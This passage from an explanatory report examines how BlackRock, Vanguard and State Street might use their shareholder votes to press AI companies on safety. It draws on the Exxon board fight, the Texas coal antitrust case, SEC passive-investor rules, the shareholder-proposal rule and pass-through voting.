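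Exxon fought back by adding three directors of its own choice. It also announced a low-carbon business and plans to cut its direct emissions, according to Inside Climate News' *Q&A* with the head of the campaign. Exxon expected to spend $35 million on the contest, compared with $12.5 million for Engine No. 1, according to Semafor's *ExxonMobil turns to retail investors to neuter activist threat*.

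Engine No. 1 also had help from Climate Action 100+, a coalition of investors that presses large polluters. According to *SEC's Closed Climate Probe Has Lessons for Asset Managers* (Hunter, 2026), the coalition changed its rules in April 2021 so that it could point its members to important director elections, and then flagged Exxon's.

The table shows which of Engine No. 1's candidates each manager supported on 26 May 2021.

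| Candidate | BlackRock | Vanguard | State Street | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gregory Goff | Yes | Yes | No | Won |
| Kaisa Hietala | Yes | Yes | Yes | Won |
| Alexander Karsner | Yes | No | Yes | Won |
| Anders Runevad | No | No | No | Lost |

BlackRock said its votes reflected concern about Exxon's strategy and its likely effect on long-term financial performance. Vanguard wanted a better mix of skills on the board.

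Karsner's result was so close that Exxon couldn't announce it on the day. In the final count he received 1,218 million votes, 73 million more than the best-placed loser. BlackRock held about 283 million Exxon shares, so if it voted them all for Karsner, he would have lost without its support. Hunter reports that the head of Ceres, a non-profit that helps run Climate Action 100+, emailed BlackRock afterwards: "Your votes helped to change the course of history."

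### Did the new directors change Exxon?

In May 2024 Exxon completed its $60 billion purchase of Pioneer Natural Resources, which more than doubled its production in Texas's Permian Basin oil region, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *The Revolution That Wasn't* (2024). Engine No. 1's directors voted for the deal, as the conservative National Legal and Policy Center noted in *Insurgent Climate-Focused Exxon Directors Vote FOR Acquisition of Drilling Giant*.

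Andrew Logan of Ceres sees more of a change. He told Sustainable Investor that Exxon had refused for 20 years to set even a simple emissions target and had never let investors meet the board, and that the campaign ended this. Ceres had worked for that result, so it isn't a neutral judge. Some of Exxon's climate plans came before the vote, which suggests that the threat of losing board seats helped prompt them.

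Exxon has since made another defeat less likely. It sued shareholders to stop a vote on emissions, according to the campaign group Follow This, and it set up a system that lets small shareholders automatically vote as the board recommends. Individuals owned about 47% of Exxon in 2021, and Karsner's margin was 1.7% of the shares, so a small fraction of them could reverse a similar result.

The new directors didn't necessarily betray the managers who elected them when Exxon bought Pioneer. BlackRock and Vanguard had asked for more energy experience on the board, and they got it in Goff, who had worked in the industry for over 40 years. Neither manager had asked Exxon to produce less oil. The three new directors were also a minority on a board of 12. If an AI company's shareholders elected safety experts in the hope of better returns, those experts might likewise vote to build a larger model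 that looked profitable.

### Did emissions fall where the managers owned more?

Exxon is only one company. *The Big Three and Corporate Carbon Emissions Around the World* (Ormazabal, Azar and colleagues, 2020) covered a wide range of companies from 2005 to 2018. It found that the managers were more likely to hold talks with companies that had high emissions. Among members of the MSCI World index, which covers large companies in rich countries, a rise of 2.1 percentage points in the managers' combined stake was associated with about 2% lower emissions.

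The link appeared only once the managers held more than about 3% to 4% of a company. It grew stronger in later years, as the managers began to talk more about climate, and it came more from BlackRock and State Street than from Vanguard, which made fewer commitments. Companies outside the index showed no such link, but those inside it produced 56% of the sample's emissions, so even a small effect there would matter.

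This pattern is consistent with the managers' pressure having worked, but it doesn't prove that it did. Ormazabal and colleagues allowed for lasting differences between companies and for trends within industries and countries, but they couldn't rule out that another change at a company affected both its emissions and its ownership. New executives, for example, might close old plants and make the company attractive enough to enter more indices.

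They also used the border between the Russell 1000 and Russell 2000 indices, as Appel and colleagues did in their study of boards. There, one extra percentage point of ownership was associated with 5% to 7% lower emissions. That is a much larger reduction than the 1% to 3.4% implied by their main estimates, and they warn against applying the result to other companies. They conclude that their evidence isn't enough to show that ownership caused the lower emissions.

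The study of women on boards has an advantage over the research on emissions, because the managers' campaigns had starting dates and outsiders could count the resulting changes in their votes. Emissions are also harder to interpret than board seats, because a company can lower its own emissions by selling a coal power station that keeps running under a new owner.

### Why the managers pulled back

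The coalition Climate Action 100+ began in 2017 by asking companies to set targets, oversee climate risk and disclose their progress. By 2023 it had over 700 members with $68 trillion in assets, but they rarely put much pressure on the worst polluters, according to an analysis in Hart Energy of voting records. That year the coalition began asking companies to actually cut emissions by 2030.

BlackRock, which had joined in 2020, largely stepped back in early 2024, citing legal considerations (Almazora, 2026, *SEC spares fund giants charges but warns on Exxon climate campaign*). State Street left at the same time. Vanguard had never joined, but it had quit another climate alliance in 2022.

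By then Republicans were attacking the managers. A committee of the House of Representatives subpoenaed documents from all three, and in a 2024 report, *Climate Control*, its Republican majority accused Climate Action 100+ of collusion. Republican-led states sued large managers over their climate commitments. House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2024) replied that the campaign came from groups tied to the oil and gas industry and conservative donors.

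Climate activists were dissatisfied too. Some occupied BlackRock's Paris office in early 2020, according to IESE Insight's *The sweeping change of net zero emissions*. *Climate in the Boardroom* (2022) criticized the four largest asset managers for supporting between 96% and 100% of directors at the companies that matter most for the climate. Pension funds are important customers for asset managers, and those in Climate Action 100+ also pushed the managers to take tougher positions, according to Almazora. No voting record could have satisfied both these critics and the Republicans, who alone could issue subpoenas.

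Other investors retreated as well. In 2025, for the first time in six years, no environmental proposal passed at a US company, according to Follow This. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *2026 Annual Report and Proxy Season* reports that ISS supported none of them and suggests political pressure and better disclosure by companies as reasons. Shareholders filed even fewer environmental and social proposals in 2026, according to Goldberg, Sasfai and Mencher (2026) in *2026 Shareholder Proposal Season Early Review and Look Ahead to 2027*.

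### Would a campaign on AI have the same advantages?

The campaign for women on boards made a demand that anyone could check. Exxon's poor returns gave shareholders a reason to complain, and an outside fund ran the campaign there. Shareholders at Exxon and at most companies in the first campaign had one vote per share. Both campaigns began before the political backlash against the managers had built up. The table compares the five AI companies on the first four of these conditions.

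| Company | A demand that is easy to check | A case based on returns | An outside campaigner | One vote per share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Possible | Partial: misuse by customers | Yes, but only for proposals | Yes |
| Amazon | Possible | Yes: spending on data centres | Yes, for proposals and protest votes | Yes |
| Nvidia | Hard to find | Weak | None prominent on AI | Yes |
| Alphabet | Yes: outside audits | Yes: spending on data centres | Yes, but only for proposals | No |
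| Meta | Yes: outside audits | Yes: spending on data centres | Yes, but only for proposals | No |

Managers could demand that companies let independent experts test each major model before release and publish who the experts were. Checking compliance would be much closer to counting women on a board than it would be with a demand to develop AI more slowly, which is a poor one for this purpose because outsiders can't easily measure a company's pace or agree on the right one. Google and Meta have already accepted outside audits in the White House accord of September 2026, so a manager could ask whether the audits took place. Nvidia signed too, but it affects AI development mainly by selling chips, and tests of its own models would not cover the effect of those sales.

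Even if the audits took place, researchers would struggle to tell whether a campaign had made models safer, because AI safety has no measure equivalent to tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted.

A clear demand doesn't guarantee support either. SHARE's proposal to put AI risks in the charter of Alphabet's audit committee was easy to check, but it got 3.7% of the vote. In 2017 the managers chose the demand themselves and enforced it with votes on directors, rather than waiting for someone else's proposal and rejecting it.

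The returns are a bigger obstacle. Engine No. 1 could point to a company that had just lost $22.4 billion, while AI has made the managers' clients a great deal of money. The best financial argument for restraint is that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta may be spending too much on data centres, as SOC Investment Group's proposals imply. A few bad quarters would make that argument much stronger. At Microsoft, shareholders can argue that misuse of its cloud and AI services could drive away customers and lead to lawsuits. That is a reason for better checks, but not much of a reason for slower development. Nvidia profits when the others build faster, so its returns would mostly be an argument for speed.

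A campaigner doesn't need a large stake. The 56 shareholders behind this year's human rights proposal at Microsoft own about 0.01% of the company, half the percentage Engine No. 1 had at Exxon. But they are only asking for a report, and the filers of AI proposals at the other companies have mostly asked for reports too. SOC went furthest, calling for votes against certain Amazon directors, who still got at least 90% of the vote. Somebody would have to find credible board candidates and spend millions of dollars before the managers could repeat what they did at Exxon.

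Even a modest shareholder proposal has become harder to put to a vote. *From Scorched Earth to Mars* (Garland, 2026) reports that New York City's pension funds had to sue AT&T in 2026 to get one onto the ballot. A campaigner with enough money could avoid that problem by nominating a rival slate of directors, which doesn't go through the same process.

At Alphabet and Meta, no campaigner could win without the founders' support. A campaign there could still embarrass directors, and the women-on-boards study suggests that directors care about losing support even when they keep their seats. But a director whom Mark Zuckerberg wants on Meta's board has less reason to worry about what index-fund managers think.

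Political tolerance for pressure from the managers is similar for all five companies. Asking for outside audits should be less controversial than asking for climate targets, because the White House has signed an accord that includes such audits. The government would probably resist a demand to slow down much more strongly, because it wants American companies to lead. Critics also object to the managers' power however they use it, and the SEC warned in October 2026 that organised campaigns could make the managers lose their status as passive investors.

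One manager could most closely repeat the 2017 campaign by announcing, a year ahead, that it will oppose the chair of whichever committee oversees AI at any company that releases a major model without outside tests. State Street could go first again. It holds less than 5% of each of the five companies, so on its own it doesn't have to file as a passive investor at any of them.

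## Would US law let the managers press AI companies together?

Any one of the three managers can lawfully ask an AI company how it tests its models and which directors oversee the risks. If the managers agreed to press several AI companies to slow down, they would run a serious legal risk. In August 2025 a federal judge let 13 states go ahead with most of a lawsuit accusing BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street of jointly pressing coal producers to mine less. Vanguard has since paid $29.5 million to settle. No court seems to have decided a similar case about AI, so the coal case is the best guide.

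### When does a passive investor stop being passive?

BlackRock and Vanguard may report their stakes in a company on the short Schedule 13G only while they don't intend to change or influence control of it. A manager that can no longer use Schedule 13G for a company must file the longer Schedule 13D within five business days and keep it up to date. SEC rules also bar the manager from voting the shares or buying more from the moment its intent changes until ten days after it files. An S&P 500 fund has to buy Microsoft shares whenever savers add money, so even a short ban on buying could make it drift from its index.

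In guidance of 11 February 2025, SEC staff interpreted "influencing control" to include more than takeovers. A manager can still tell executives its views and how they might affect its votes. But it may no longer count as passive if it makes its support for directors depend on the company taking a particular step, for example on a social or environmental policy. BlackRock and Vanguard responded by temporarily cutting back on company meetings, Almazora reports. In September 2026 the SEC clarified that routine engagement was safe. According to Hunter, a manager doesn't lose its passive status just by joining talks that a company has requested about an upcoming vote.

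The clarification helps BlackRock, because companies ask for most of its meetings. But the clarification doesn't clearly protect threats to vote against particular directors, the tactic that put more women on boards. A manager that told Microsoft it would oppose a director unless the company hired outside testers would be attaching a condition to its vote.

The SEC's report on the 2021 Exxon vote, published on 7 October 2026, warned that a manager could put its passive status at risk by belonging to an organisation that promotes rival directors at a specific company. The SEC brought no charges after investigating for about a year, but one SEC official told the Financial Times that those involved "came very close to not being passive", according to Almazora. The SEC wants large investors to review their reporting duties before the 2027 annual meeting season.

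Investors who agree to act together in voting are what the law calls a group, and a group that owns more than 5% of a company must file a Schedule 13D. The agreement doesn't have to be written. If a coalition singles out an election, its members lobby each other and they then vote the same way, the SEC may treat that as evidence of an agreement. Investors who reach the same decision independently are not a group. When BlackRock joined Climate Action 100+, it said that it alone would decide how to vote, but in the SEC's view such a statement counts only if the investor acts accordingly.

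The group rule limits what State Street could do with other investors. It holds 4.1% of Microsoft, which is below the 5% filing threshold, so it has no passive status there to lose. But if it agreed with Norway's sovereign wealth fund, which held 1.35% in late 2025, to oppose the same director, they would together hold about 5.5% and would have to file as a group. Either investor could independently vote against the director and publish its reasons without having to file as a group.

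### What the states say happened in coal

Texas and ten other states sued the three managers in November 2024, and two more states had joined by January 2025. Each manager owned shares in nine listed US coal producers. Together they held 25% to 34% of each of seven of these companies, and 8% and 11% of the other two. The states are suing under two federal antitrust laws and state laws.

Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids anyone to acquire shares if the purchase, or the later use of the shares, may substantially lessen competition. It exempts investors who meet two conditions:

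1. They buy the shares solely for investment.
2. They don't use them, "by voting or otherwise", to lessen competition substantially or to try to.

The second condition applies for as long as the investor owns the shares, so a manager could meet it for twenty years and then lose the exemption through one campaign.

Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violating it requires at least two parties, whereas one investor can violate the Clayton Act alone.

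The states allege that the managers joined climate coalitions at around the same time, publicly promised to work towards net zero emissions, and then pressed the coal companies in meetings or by voting against directors. Between 2019 and 2022, coal prices rose by 21% to 25% in the two markets at issue, while the companies' output fell by 18% to 19%. Privately owned producers in one of those markets raised their output by 6%. The managers reply that the comparison should start in 2020, after the pandemic had cut demand, and that output rose after that. BlackRock blames a long decline in demand from power stations, according to Law360's *State of Texas/Ken Paxton Aty General et al v. BlackRock, Inc*.

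On 1 August 2025, Judge Jeremy Kernodle of the US District Court for the Eastern District of Texas let most of the claims proceed (*Memorandum Opinion and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, 2025). At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so the ruling doesn't establish that the managers did anything wrong. Kernodle called it "a close call" whether the states had plausibly alleged an agreement. He found that joining the same coalition was not direct evidence of an agreement, because the managers had made their promises to the public and not necessarily to each other. But he found their similar conduct, together with shared moral and financial motives, enough to make an agreement plausible.

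SIFMA (2025), a trade association for securities firms, had argued that it would be unprecedented to hold an investor liable just for owning and voting small stakes in rivals. Judge Kernodle knew of no earlier ruling on whether such holdings could violate the Clayton Act. But he answered that the states were objecting to how the managers had used their shares, not just to their owning them.

BlackRock and State Street are still fighting the case. In March 2026 they asked the court to throw out claims based on electricity bills, which they consider too far removed from coal. The states filed their response in April, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *Texas v. BlackRock, Inc* page. The parties are aiming for a trial in 2028, according to NTD's *Vanguard, World’s 2nd Largest Fund Manager, Settles Coal Lawsuit With States*.

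### What Vanguard gave up

Vanguard settled on 25 February 2026 without admitting wrongdoing. It promised that for five years it would not direct companies' business strategies, nominate directors, file shareholder proposals or threaten to sell shares to get its way. The promises cover more than climate, and they bind any team that takes over Vanguard's stewardship, presumably including its two new teams.

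Under the settlement, Vanguard can still vote and can talk to companies about board oversight and material risks that the SEC requires them to disclose, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray's note *Vanguard Settles Texas Coal Antitrust Suit* (2026). But it had to leave the investor network PRI and can't take part in organisations that campaign for specific output or emissions targets. That ban might well cover a coalition that wanted to cap the size of training runs.

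Ropes & Gray thinks the settlement mostly restates what managers already did. *Vanguard Settles on ESG*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that Vanguard gave up its best tools, because it also promised not to oppose directors as a way to change a company's environmental or social conduct. Both descriptions fit Vanguard's voting record, because Vanguard was hardly using the tools it gave up. But if Vanguard came to care more about AI, it would probably have to wait until 2031 to use them.

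### Why a joint slowdown would resemble the coal case

Suppose the three managers wrote to Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta and asked each to wait six months before releasing its next model.

| | Coal, as the states allege | A joint request to slow AI |
|---|---|---|
| Managers' combined stake | 25% to 34% at seven of nine companies | 18% to 22%, but 8% of the votes at Alphabet and Meta |
| What rivals should do | Mine less coal | Release models later |
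| Moral motive | Limit climate change | Prevent a disaster |
| Financial motive | Higher coal profits | Less costly competition, and a lower risk to the whole portfolio |

The smaller stakes might not protect the managers. In 1957 the Supreme Court held that the chemical company du Pont could influence General Motors through a 23% stake, and the managers hold 22% of Microsoft. They would have a better defence at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg can outvote them.

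AI companies would probably keep growing during a slowdown, but that isn't a defence either. In their *Statement of Interest of the Federal Trade Commission and the United States* (2025), which supported the states, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the US Department of Justice say courts should compare output with what companies would have produced without the pressure. By that test, a company that released three models in a year instead of four would have cut its output, even if it had released only two the year before.

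Good intentions wouldn't excuse the managers. The two agencies wrote that concern for the climate doesn't excuse the alleged conduct, just as it wouldn't excuse airlines that fixed prices and so flew less. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar argument about safety. The National Society of Professional Engineers had barred its members from competing on price because it thought low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court held that nobody can defend a restraint on competition by arguing that competition itself is harmful. The argument that AI companies should race less because the race is dangerous is close to the one the Court rejected. Hanawalt and Fitch (2026) note that US enforcers also haven't endorsed cooperation between competitors for the sake of sustainability.

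The managers would have one legal advantage over the AI companies. If rival companies agreed to produce less, a court would normally condemn the agreement without studying its effects. Kernodle declined to treat an agreement among investors so strictly, because courts had never dealt with one like it. The states therefore have to show that the agreement harmed or could have harmed customers through higher prices, lower output or worse products. In an AI case, the managers could argue that an untested model is a worse product, which stands a better chance than the claim that competition is dangerous because it is an argument about quality.

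This advantage could disappear if the managers became go-betweens. In a 1939 case that the agencies cite, the manager of two cinema companies sent eight film distributors the same letter, asking them to restrict how cinemas could show certain films. Each distributor could see that the others had received it, and they imposed the restrictions. The Supreme Court held that knowingly joining such a plan was enough for an illegal conspiracy, even without an earlier agreement. If the managers wrote to five AI companies asking them to pause, and told each that the other four had received the same request, this would look very similar.

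### What one manager can ask for

The agencies say that a passive manager may talk to directors about oversight, board size, pay policies and public reporting, because such requests rarely affect prices or output. They say the manager may not push rivals into operational decisions that make them compete less. By this standard, a manager may ask AI companies which directors read a model's safety tests, but may not press them for a six-month delay.

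Outside testing falls in between, because it changes what a company does and can delay a release. Kernodle discussed an earlier case about a trade association that let manufacturers put its logo on products meeting its quality standards. The arrangement was lawful because manufacturers could still sell products without the logo. By analogy, a manager would be safest asking a company to have each model tested and publish the results. If the manager demanded that no company release a model that failed a particular test, it would be deciding what the companies could sell.

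Even a request for disclosure can create legal risk if it concerns future plans. The states also claim that the managers agreed to make coal companies reveal planned production, which would have let rivals see how much each intended to mine. Kernodle allowed that claim to proceed too. *Shareholder Engagement Considerations in light of Texas v. Blackrock* (2025), a note by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb, lists similar votes on disclosure among the allegations that the court relied on. So a manager should ask an AI company about tests of existing models, not about when it will release the next one or how much computing power it will use. There is also a safety reason to avoid those questions, since teams in Armstrong and colleagues' race model take more risks when they know each other's capabilities.

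A manager that acts alone avoids most of the legal risk under the Sherman Act, but not under the Clayton Act. The agencies give the example of an investor urging a company to leave one market for a more profitable one. Such advice is normally lawful, even though output in the first market falls, but it could break the law if the investor also owns a rival that gains when the company leaves. A fund that owned Alphabet and no other AI company could therefore urge it to stop training frontier models and rent out its chips instead. BlackRock would take a greater legal risk by urging the same thing, because its clients also own Microsoft and Meta.

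### Who would put AI on the ballot?

Index-fund managers can vote on AI proposals only if somebody else files them, since they don't file their own. SEC Rule 14a-8 requires a company to print a qualifying shareholder's proposal in its proxy statement, unless one of the rule's exceptions applies. For example, a company may leave out a proposal on much the same subject as one that recently got less than 5% of the vote, or less than 15% if shareholders have voted on the subject twice within five years. Alphabet could therefore leave out another proposal like SHARE's, which got 3.7%, and Microsoft could leave out the one on AI data if it were filed again, since it fell to 13.36% on its second vote.

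Companies used to ask whether SEC staff objected before leaving out a shareholder proposal. In November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop giving their views on most exclusions for the 2026 season. Companies then had to decide themselves whether the rule allowed an exclusion, and a shareholder who disagreed could sue, as New York City's pension funds did with AT&T. Suing is expensive for a small religious order with a few thousand dollars' worth of shares.

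The SEC went further in September 2026, when its *Rescission of Rule 14a-8’s Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (2026) proposed abolishing the rule. State law and each company's own rules would then determine whether shareholders could make proposals. The SEC argues that Congress never gave it the authority to make the rule, and that there are also policy reasons to drop it. Supporters of the change can point to the cost of handling proposals that nearly everybody rejects, such as the two at Microsoft that got less than 1% of the vote.

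Defenders of the rule can answer that the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 lets the SEC regulate how companies ask shareholders for their votes, and that the SEC has had a rule on shareholder proposals since 1942. A ballot that omits the questions shareholders intend to raise gives voters incomplete information. State law barely covers advisory proposals, so without the rule boards would be much freer to refuse them. Filing a proposal costs very little, while a contest for board seats like the one at Exxon costs millions of dollars.

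A shareholder could still raise a request at the meeting where state law allowed it, but most investors vote in advance by authorising the company's representatives to vote for them. The SEC proposes to let companies use those votes on more of the requests that aren't in the proxy statement, unless a shareholder opts out, and boards would usually cast them against the requests.

Microsoft has agreed to keep shareholders' proposal rights through 2027. If the rule ends and other companies don't make similar promises, the managers would lose their easiest way to express a view on AI, which is to vote for other shareholders' proposals at little legal risk. They would have to rely on private talks and votes on directors, which put their passive status at risk.

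### May a manager count harm to the whole portfolio?

A fund manager has a fiduciary duty to act in its clients' interests rather than its own, and in US law the client is normally the fund. The manager can therefore consider the harm that Microsoft might do to other companies that the same fund owns, but it can't sacrifice one fund's returns to help another fund. Vanguard's settlement similarly requires it to seek the best long-term returns for the investors in each fund.

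In the earlier break-even example, a slowdown pays off for a broad index fund if it cuts the risk of disaster by more than 3 percentage points. A technology fund that held only AI companies would need a cut of more than 10 points, because the slowdown would cost it more. If the manager expected a cut of 5 points, it should vote the broad fund's shares for the slowdown and the technology fund's shares against it. Harm to people outside the fund counts only if it eventually lowers the fund's returns.

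Managers of retirement money have extra reason to document their financial case. In January 2025 a federal judge in Texas found that American Airlines had been disloyal to employees in its retirement plan, partly because it let BlackRock's environmental and social aims influence how it ran the plan. The judge later awarded no damages.

Directors have less freedom than fund managers to consider the whole portfolio. In *McRitchie v. Zuckerberg* (2024), a Meta shareholder argued that the company's directors should consider how its conduct affected diversified shareholders' other investments. The Delaware Court of Chancery dismissed the case and held that directors owe their duties to shareholders as investors in that company. Meta's board can still restrain AI if it thinks this is good for Meta in the long run, but it can't knowingly make Meta less valuable to protect an index fund's other holdings.

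Fiduciary duty requires the managers to have a financial reason for seeking a slowdown. The obvious one is that savers own all the rivals and gain little when one beats another, but in an antitrust case that reason would be evidence of a motive to collude. Kernodle counted the managers' alleged gains from higher coal profits among the signs of an agreement. A manager would be safer giving a reason that applies to one company, such as that a dangerous model could lose Microsoft customers and expose it to lawsuits.

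### Three requests, from lowest to highest legal risk

1. **One manager asks Microsoft who tested its latest model, how much time they had and which directors read the results.** This carries little risk. The request is about oversight and a model that already exists, and the manager doesn't threaten anyone's seat. It could put the same questions to Amazon the next day, as long as it made its own decision to do so. Vanguard would have to be more careful than the others, and might limit itself to asking about board oversight.

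2. **One manager announces that it will oppose the director in charge of AI oversight at any company that releases a major model without outside tests.** The risk depends on who does it. BlackRock could lose its passive status, and Vanguard might break its settlement. State Street has the most freedom, because it has no passive status to lose. A published rule for all companies is probably easier to defend than a threat in a private meeting. The antitrust risk is moderate if each company can choose its own testers and release date. It would grow if the rule led all of them to delay their models.

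3. **All three managers ask the five companies to hold back their next models for six months, and promise to vote against directors who refuse.** This is by far the riskiest request. The managers would be a group with about a fifth of the shares at Microsoft and Nvidia, so they would have to file Schedule 13D. They would probably lose the Clayton Act's exemption, and anyone who proved a loss from an antitrust violation could claim three times the amount. The states in the coal case have had to infer an agreement from dates, speeches and votes. Here, plaintiffs would have it in writing.

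## Should a few asset managers hold this power, and are savers taking it back?

If BlackRock, Vanguard or State Street pressed an AI company to be more careful, a few unelected investment executives would be deciding how far to restrain a few unelected technology executives. The managers have begun to let clients direct some of the votes, but by mid-2026 clients were doing so for only about 23% of the eligible assets at BlackRock and less than 4% at Vanguard. Wider use would answer part of the objection to the managers' power, but it would also leave them with fewer votes to use on an AI company.

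### The problem of twelve

In *The Future of Corporate Governance Part I*, the law professor Coates (2019) warned that about a dozen people would soon have practical power over most US public companies. He called this the "problem of twelve", using twelve as a loose figure for a group the size of a company board. He expected such a group to control most of the 1,000 largest US companies within ten to twenty years.

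The three managers cast an average of 23.5% of the votes at S&P 500 companies in 2022, according to *Considering the Index Fund Voting Process*, Griffin's (2022) testimony to a US Senate committee. Griffin cited a forecast that this share would reach 34.3% by 2028 and 40.8% in the following decade. At Microsoft, the managers could have cast up to 32% of the votes in December 2025, which is already close to the 2028 forecast. Coates expects the growth of index funds to level off eventually, but he thinks they will own most of the shares in most companies even so.

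In his account, a dozen people have power over these companies without running them from day to day. A chief executive knows that an activist could one day challenge the board and that the index-fund managers would probably decide the result, so the chief executive listens to them now, even though a challenge may never come. This pressure works at Microsoft, but hardly at Meta.

Coates thinks founders have a better claim to control than index-fund managers do, because founders built their companies, while the managers acquired their votes as a side effect of selling cheap funds. That is a good argument about who should decide what Meta does with its profits, but it is weaker for decisions about AI. A dangerous model could harm people who have never dealt with Meta, and neither a founder nor a fund manager is accountable to them.

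The managers' expertise is also open to question. People buy index funds because they doubt that anyone can reliably pick the best companies. Yet the law review article *Mass Corporate Governance* (2026) points out that the managers of those funds then have to judge which ways of running a company are best. If a saver bought the same shares through a broker such as Robinhood, the broker could not vote them on most matters without the saver's instructions. A fund manager has a legal duty to consider voting, and in practice votes on nearly everything.

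### Who can dismiss the managers?

BlackRock and State Street are listed companies, so their shareholders elect their boards. At BlackRock, a committee of independent directors oversees stewardship policy. BlackRock votes Microsoft shares on behalf of savers in its funds, but those savers have no say over BlackRock's directors unless they also own BlackRock shares. BlackRock and State Street are both in the S&P 500, so Vanguard's funds hold some of the votes on their directors.

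One proposal at State Street asked for a report on conflicts between its clients and the executives of companies it invests in. Clients might gain if those companies did less social and environmental harm, even when their executives would not. The proposal got 7.74% of the vote, according to PRI's *State Street Corporation* page.

Investors own Vanguard's funds, and the funds own Vanguard. Even so, Coates, who invests in Vanguard funds himself, says an investor's only effective option is to sell. A fund's board can legally replace the manager, but boards rarely do.

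Even if BlackRock's clients directed every vote, the people overseeing AI companies through it would be mostly well-off and mostly American. People without investments have no say, and investors have votes in proportion to the money they invest, so a saver with $1 million counts a hundred times as much as one with $10,000. Clients in the Americas supply 68% of the money BlackRock manages, while clients in Asia and the Pacific, home to more than half of the world's people, supply 7%.

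### The managers' defence

BlackRock describes itself as one of many minority shareholders and says of the assets it manages, "It's our clients' money, not ours." Mallow (2019) defended the managers in a reply to Coates and to Bebchuk and Hirst. The defence is mainly that savers can leave, the managers publish their votes, regulators watch them, and the alternatives may be worse.

Leaving a fund is the weakest of these checks. Savers in workplace retirement plans can choose only from the funds their employer offers, and savers with ordinary accounts may owe tax on their gains if they sell. *Mass Corporate Governance* concludes that such limits make market pressure largely ineffective. A saver who left Vanguard over a vote on AI would also have to find a similar fund whose manager votes differently, and BlackRock's voting record is nearly the same as Vanguard's.

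Clients and journalists can check how a manager voted only once the votes are published. BlackRock doesn't announce its votes before meetings because it doesn't think it should influence other investors. This also means that its clients can't object before it votes.

Regulators and state governments have much more influence. They have made the managers more cautious about meeting with companies and obtained a settlement from Vanguard. But they complained that the managers pressed companies too hard, so this accountability gives managers no reason to do more about AI.

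The best defence of the managers' power is the comparison with other owners. As Coates accepts, index funds mostly replaced scattered investors who had just as little reason to study a vote. If the managers lost their votes at Microsoft, power would probably shift to its executives rather than to the public. Founder control is also harder to undo, because Meta's other shareholders can't remove Zuckerberg, while clients, courts and Congress can all reduce BlackRock's voting power.

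### Two stewardship teams at each firm

The 2026 voting season was the first in which all three managers had more than one stewardship team, according to *2026 Proxy Season Trends* (Crozier, Wolf and Kovacs, 2026). BlackRock's second team has only 13 people. State Street launched a separate sustainability service in 2025 for clients who want it (State Street, *Stewardship report 2025*, 2026).

Vanguard split its whole investment business into two arms. One manages $8.2 trillion, including bonds, and the other $2.7 trillion, according to The Daily Upside's *Vanguard Splits Into Two Investment Teams*. The first votes the shares held by the broad index funds, and the second votes those held by funds that follow one US sector or investment style. Vanguard said it wanted to "further diversify perspectives in the proxy voting ecosystem", according to ThinkAdvisor's *Vanguard Completes Split Into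 2 Advisory Businesses* (2026). The split followed years of Republican criticism of the managers' influence.

Splitting a manager's shareholder voting between two teams has changed little so far. Crozier and colleagues, who advise companies on shareholder votes, find that the two teams often vote the same way. Vanguard's two teams still have the same parent company.

If the teams did disagree, Vanguard's influence would fall sharply. Suppose the larger team voted its 552 million Microsoft shares for an AI proposal and the smaller team voted its 166 million against. The proposal would gain a net 386 million votes from Vanguard instead of 718 million.

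### How savers can vote through a fund

Pass-through voting lets a fund's investors choose how their portion of its shares is voted. For an ordinary saver it works like this:

1. The saver picks a voting policy from a short menu. If a BlackRock client in the US retail scheme doesn't choose, BlackRock's own policy applies, according to InvestmentNews' *BlackRock opens its biggest ETF to proxy voting choice*.
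2. The fund works out the saver's portion of each company. A saver with $500 of Microsoft in the fund has about 1.2 shares.
3. The fund votes that portion according to the policy, on every item at every company.

Savers therefore choose a general voting policy rather than how to vote on a particular proposal. Large institutions with separate accounts at BlackRock can also decide individual votes, so a pension fund could give instructions only on AI proposals.

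Vanguard (2026) reported in September that 507,000 investors had chosen a voting policy, up from 82,000 a year earlier. They held $151 billion, or 3.8% of the roughly $4 trillion eligible, compared with nearly $9 billion of $264 billion, or 3.4%, in 2025 (Vanguard, 2025). The amount covered by investors' choices grew mainly because Vanguard opened the scheme to many more funds, including its main S&P 500 fund. It plans to include all its US share index funds in 2027, and investors have already chosen policies for another $120 billion.

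Individual savers don't make all of these choices. The average holding is almost $300,000, presumably because the total includes large institutional accounts. Vanguard (2026) says that this year's growth came particularly from employers' retirement plans and state education savings plans. Nearly 80 retirement plans with more than a million members take part. Where a plan's trustees choose the policy, they represent the members in place of the fund manager, and the members still don't vote themselves.

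BlackRock clients were directing votes on $923 billion in June 2026, which was 23% of the $3.96 trillion eligible but only 10.5% of the $8.79 trillion BlackRock manages in share index funds and accounts. According to State Street (2025), its scheme covered about $1.9 trillion in early 2025 and offered up to 11 outside voting policies. More than 25,000 US fund investors had joined, as reported in GuruFocus' *State Street Corp (STT) Expands Proxy Voting Choice Program with Significant Adoption* (2025).

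Crozier and colleagues say the schemes haven't meaningfully affected how any of the three managers votes. Most investors either don't take part or choose the manager's own policy.

### What do savers want from AI companies?

The table shows which policies Vanguard's participants chose, weighted by the money they had invested.

| Policy | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote as each company's board recommends | 17% | 30% | 24% | 38% |
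| Vanguard's own policy | 36% | 43% | 35% | 28% |
| Egan-Jones Wealth-Focused | – | – | 23% | 22% |
| Glass Lewis ESG | 45% | 24% | 18% | 12% |
| Mirror voting | – | – | 1% | 1% |
| Not voting | 2% | 2% | – | – |

The ESG (environmental, social and governance) policy is the most likely to support AI proposals about human rights or misinformation. The Egan-Jones policy avoids supporting ESG proposals, according to ESG Today's *Vanguard Finds ESG Voting Policy by Far the Most Popular Choice*, and Vanguard's own teams have backed no environmental or social proposals in recent US proxy seasons. So about 88% of the money went to policies that would probably oppose most of the AI proposals shareholders have seen so far.

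The ESG choices cover about 0.45% of the eligible assets. If the same fraction applied to all of Vanguard's Microsoft shares, they would control about 3 million votes, far fewer than the extra 1.2 billion that this year's human rights proposal needs to pass.

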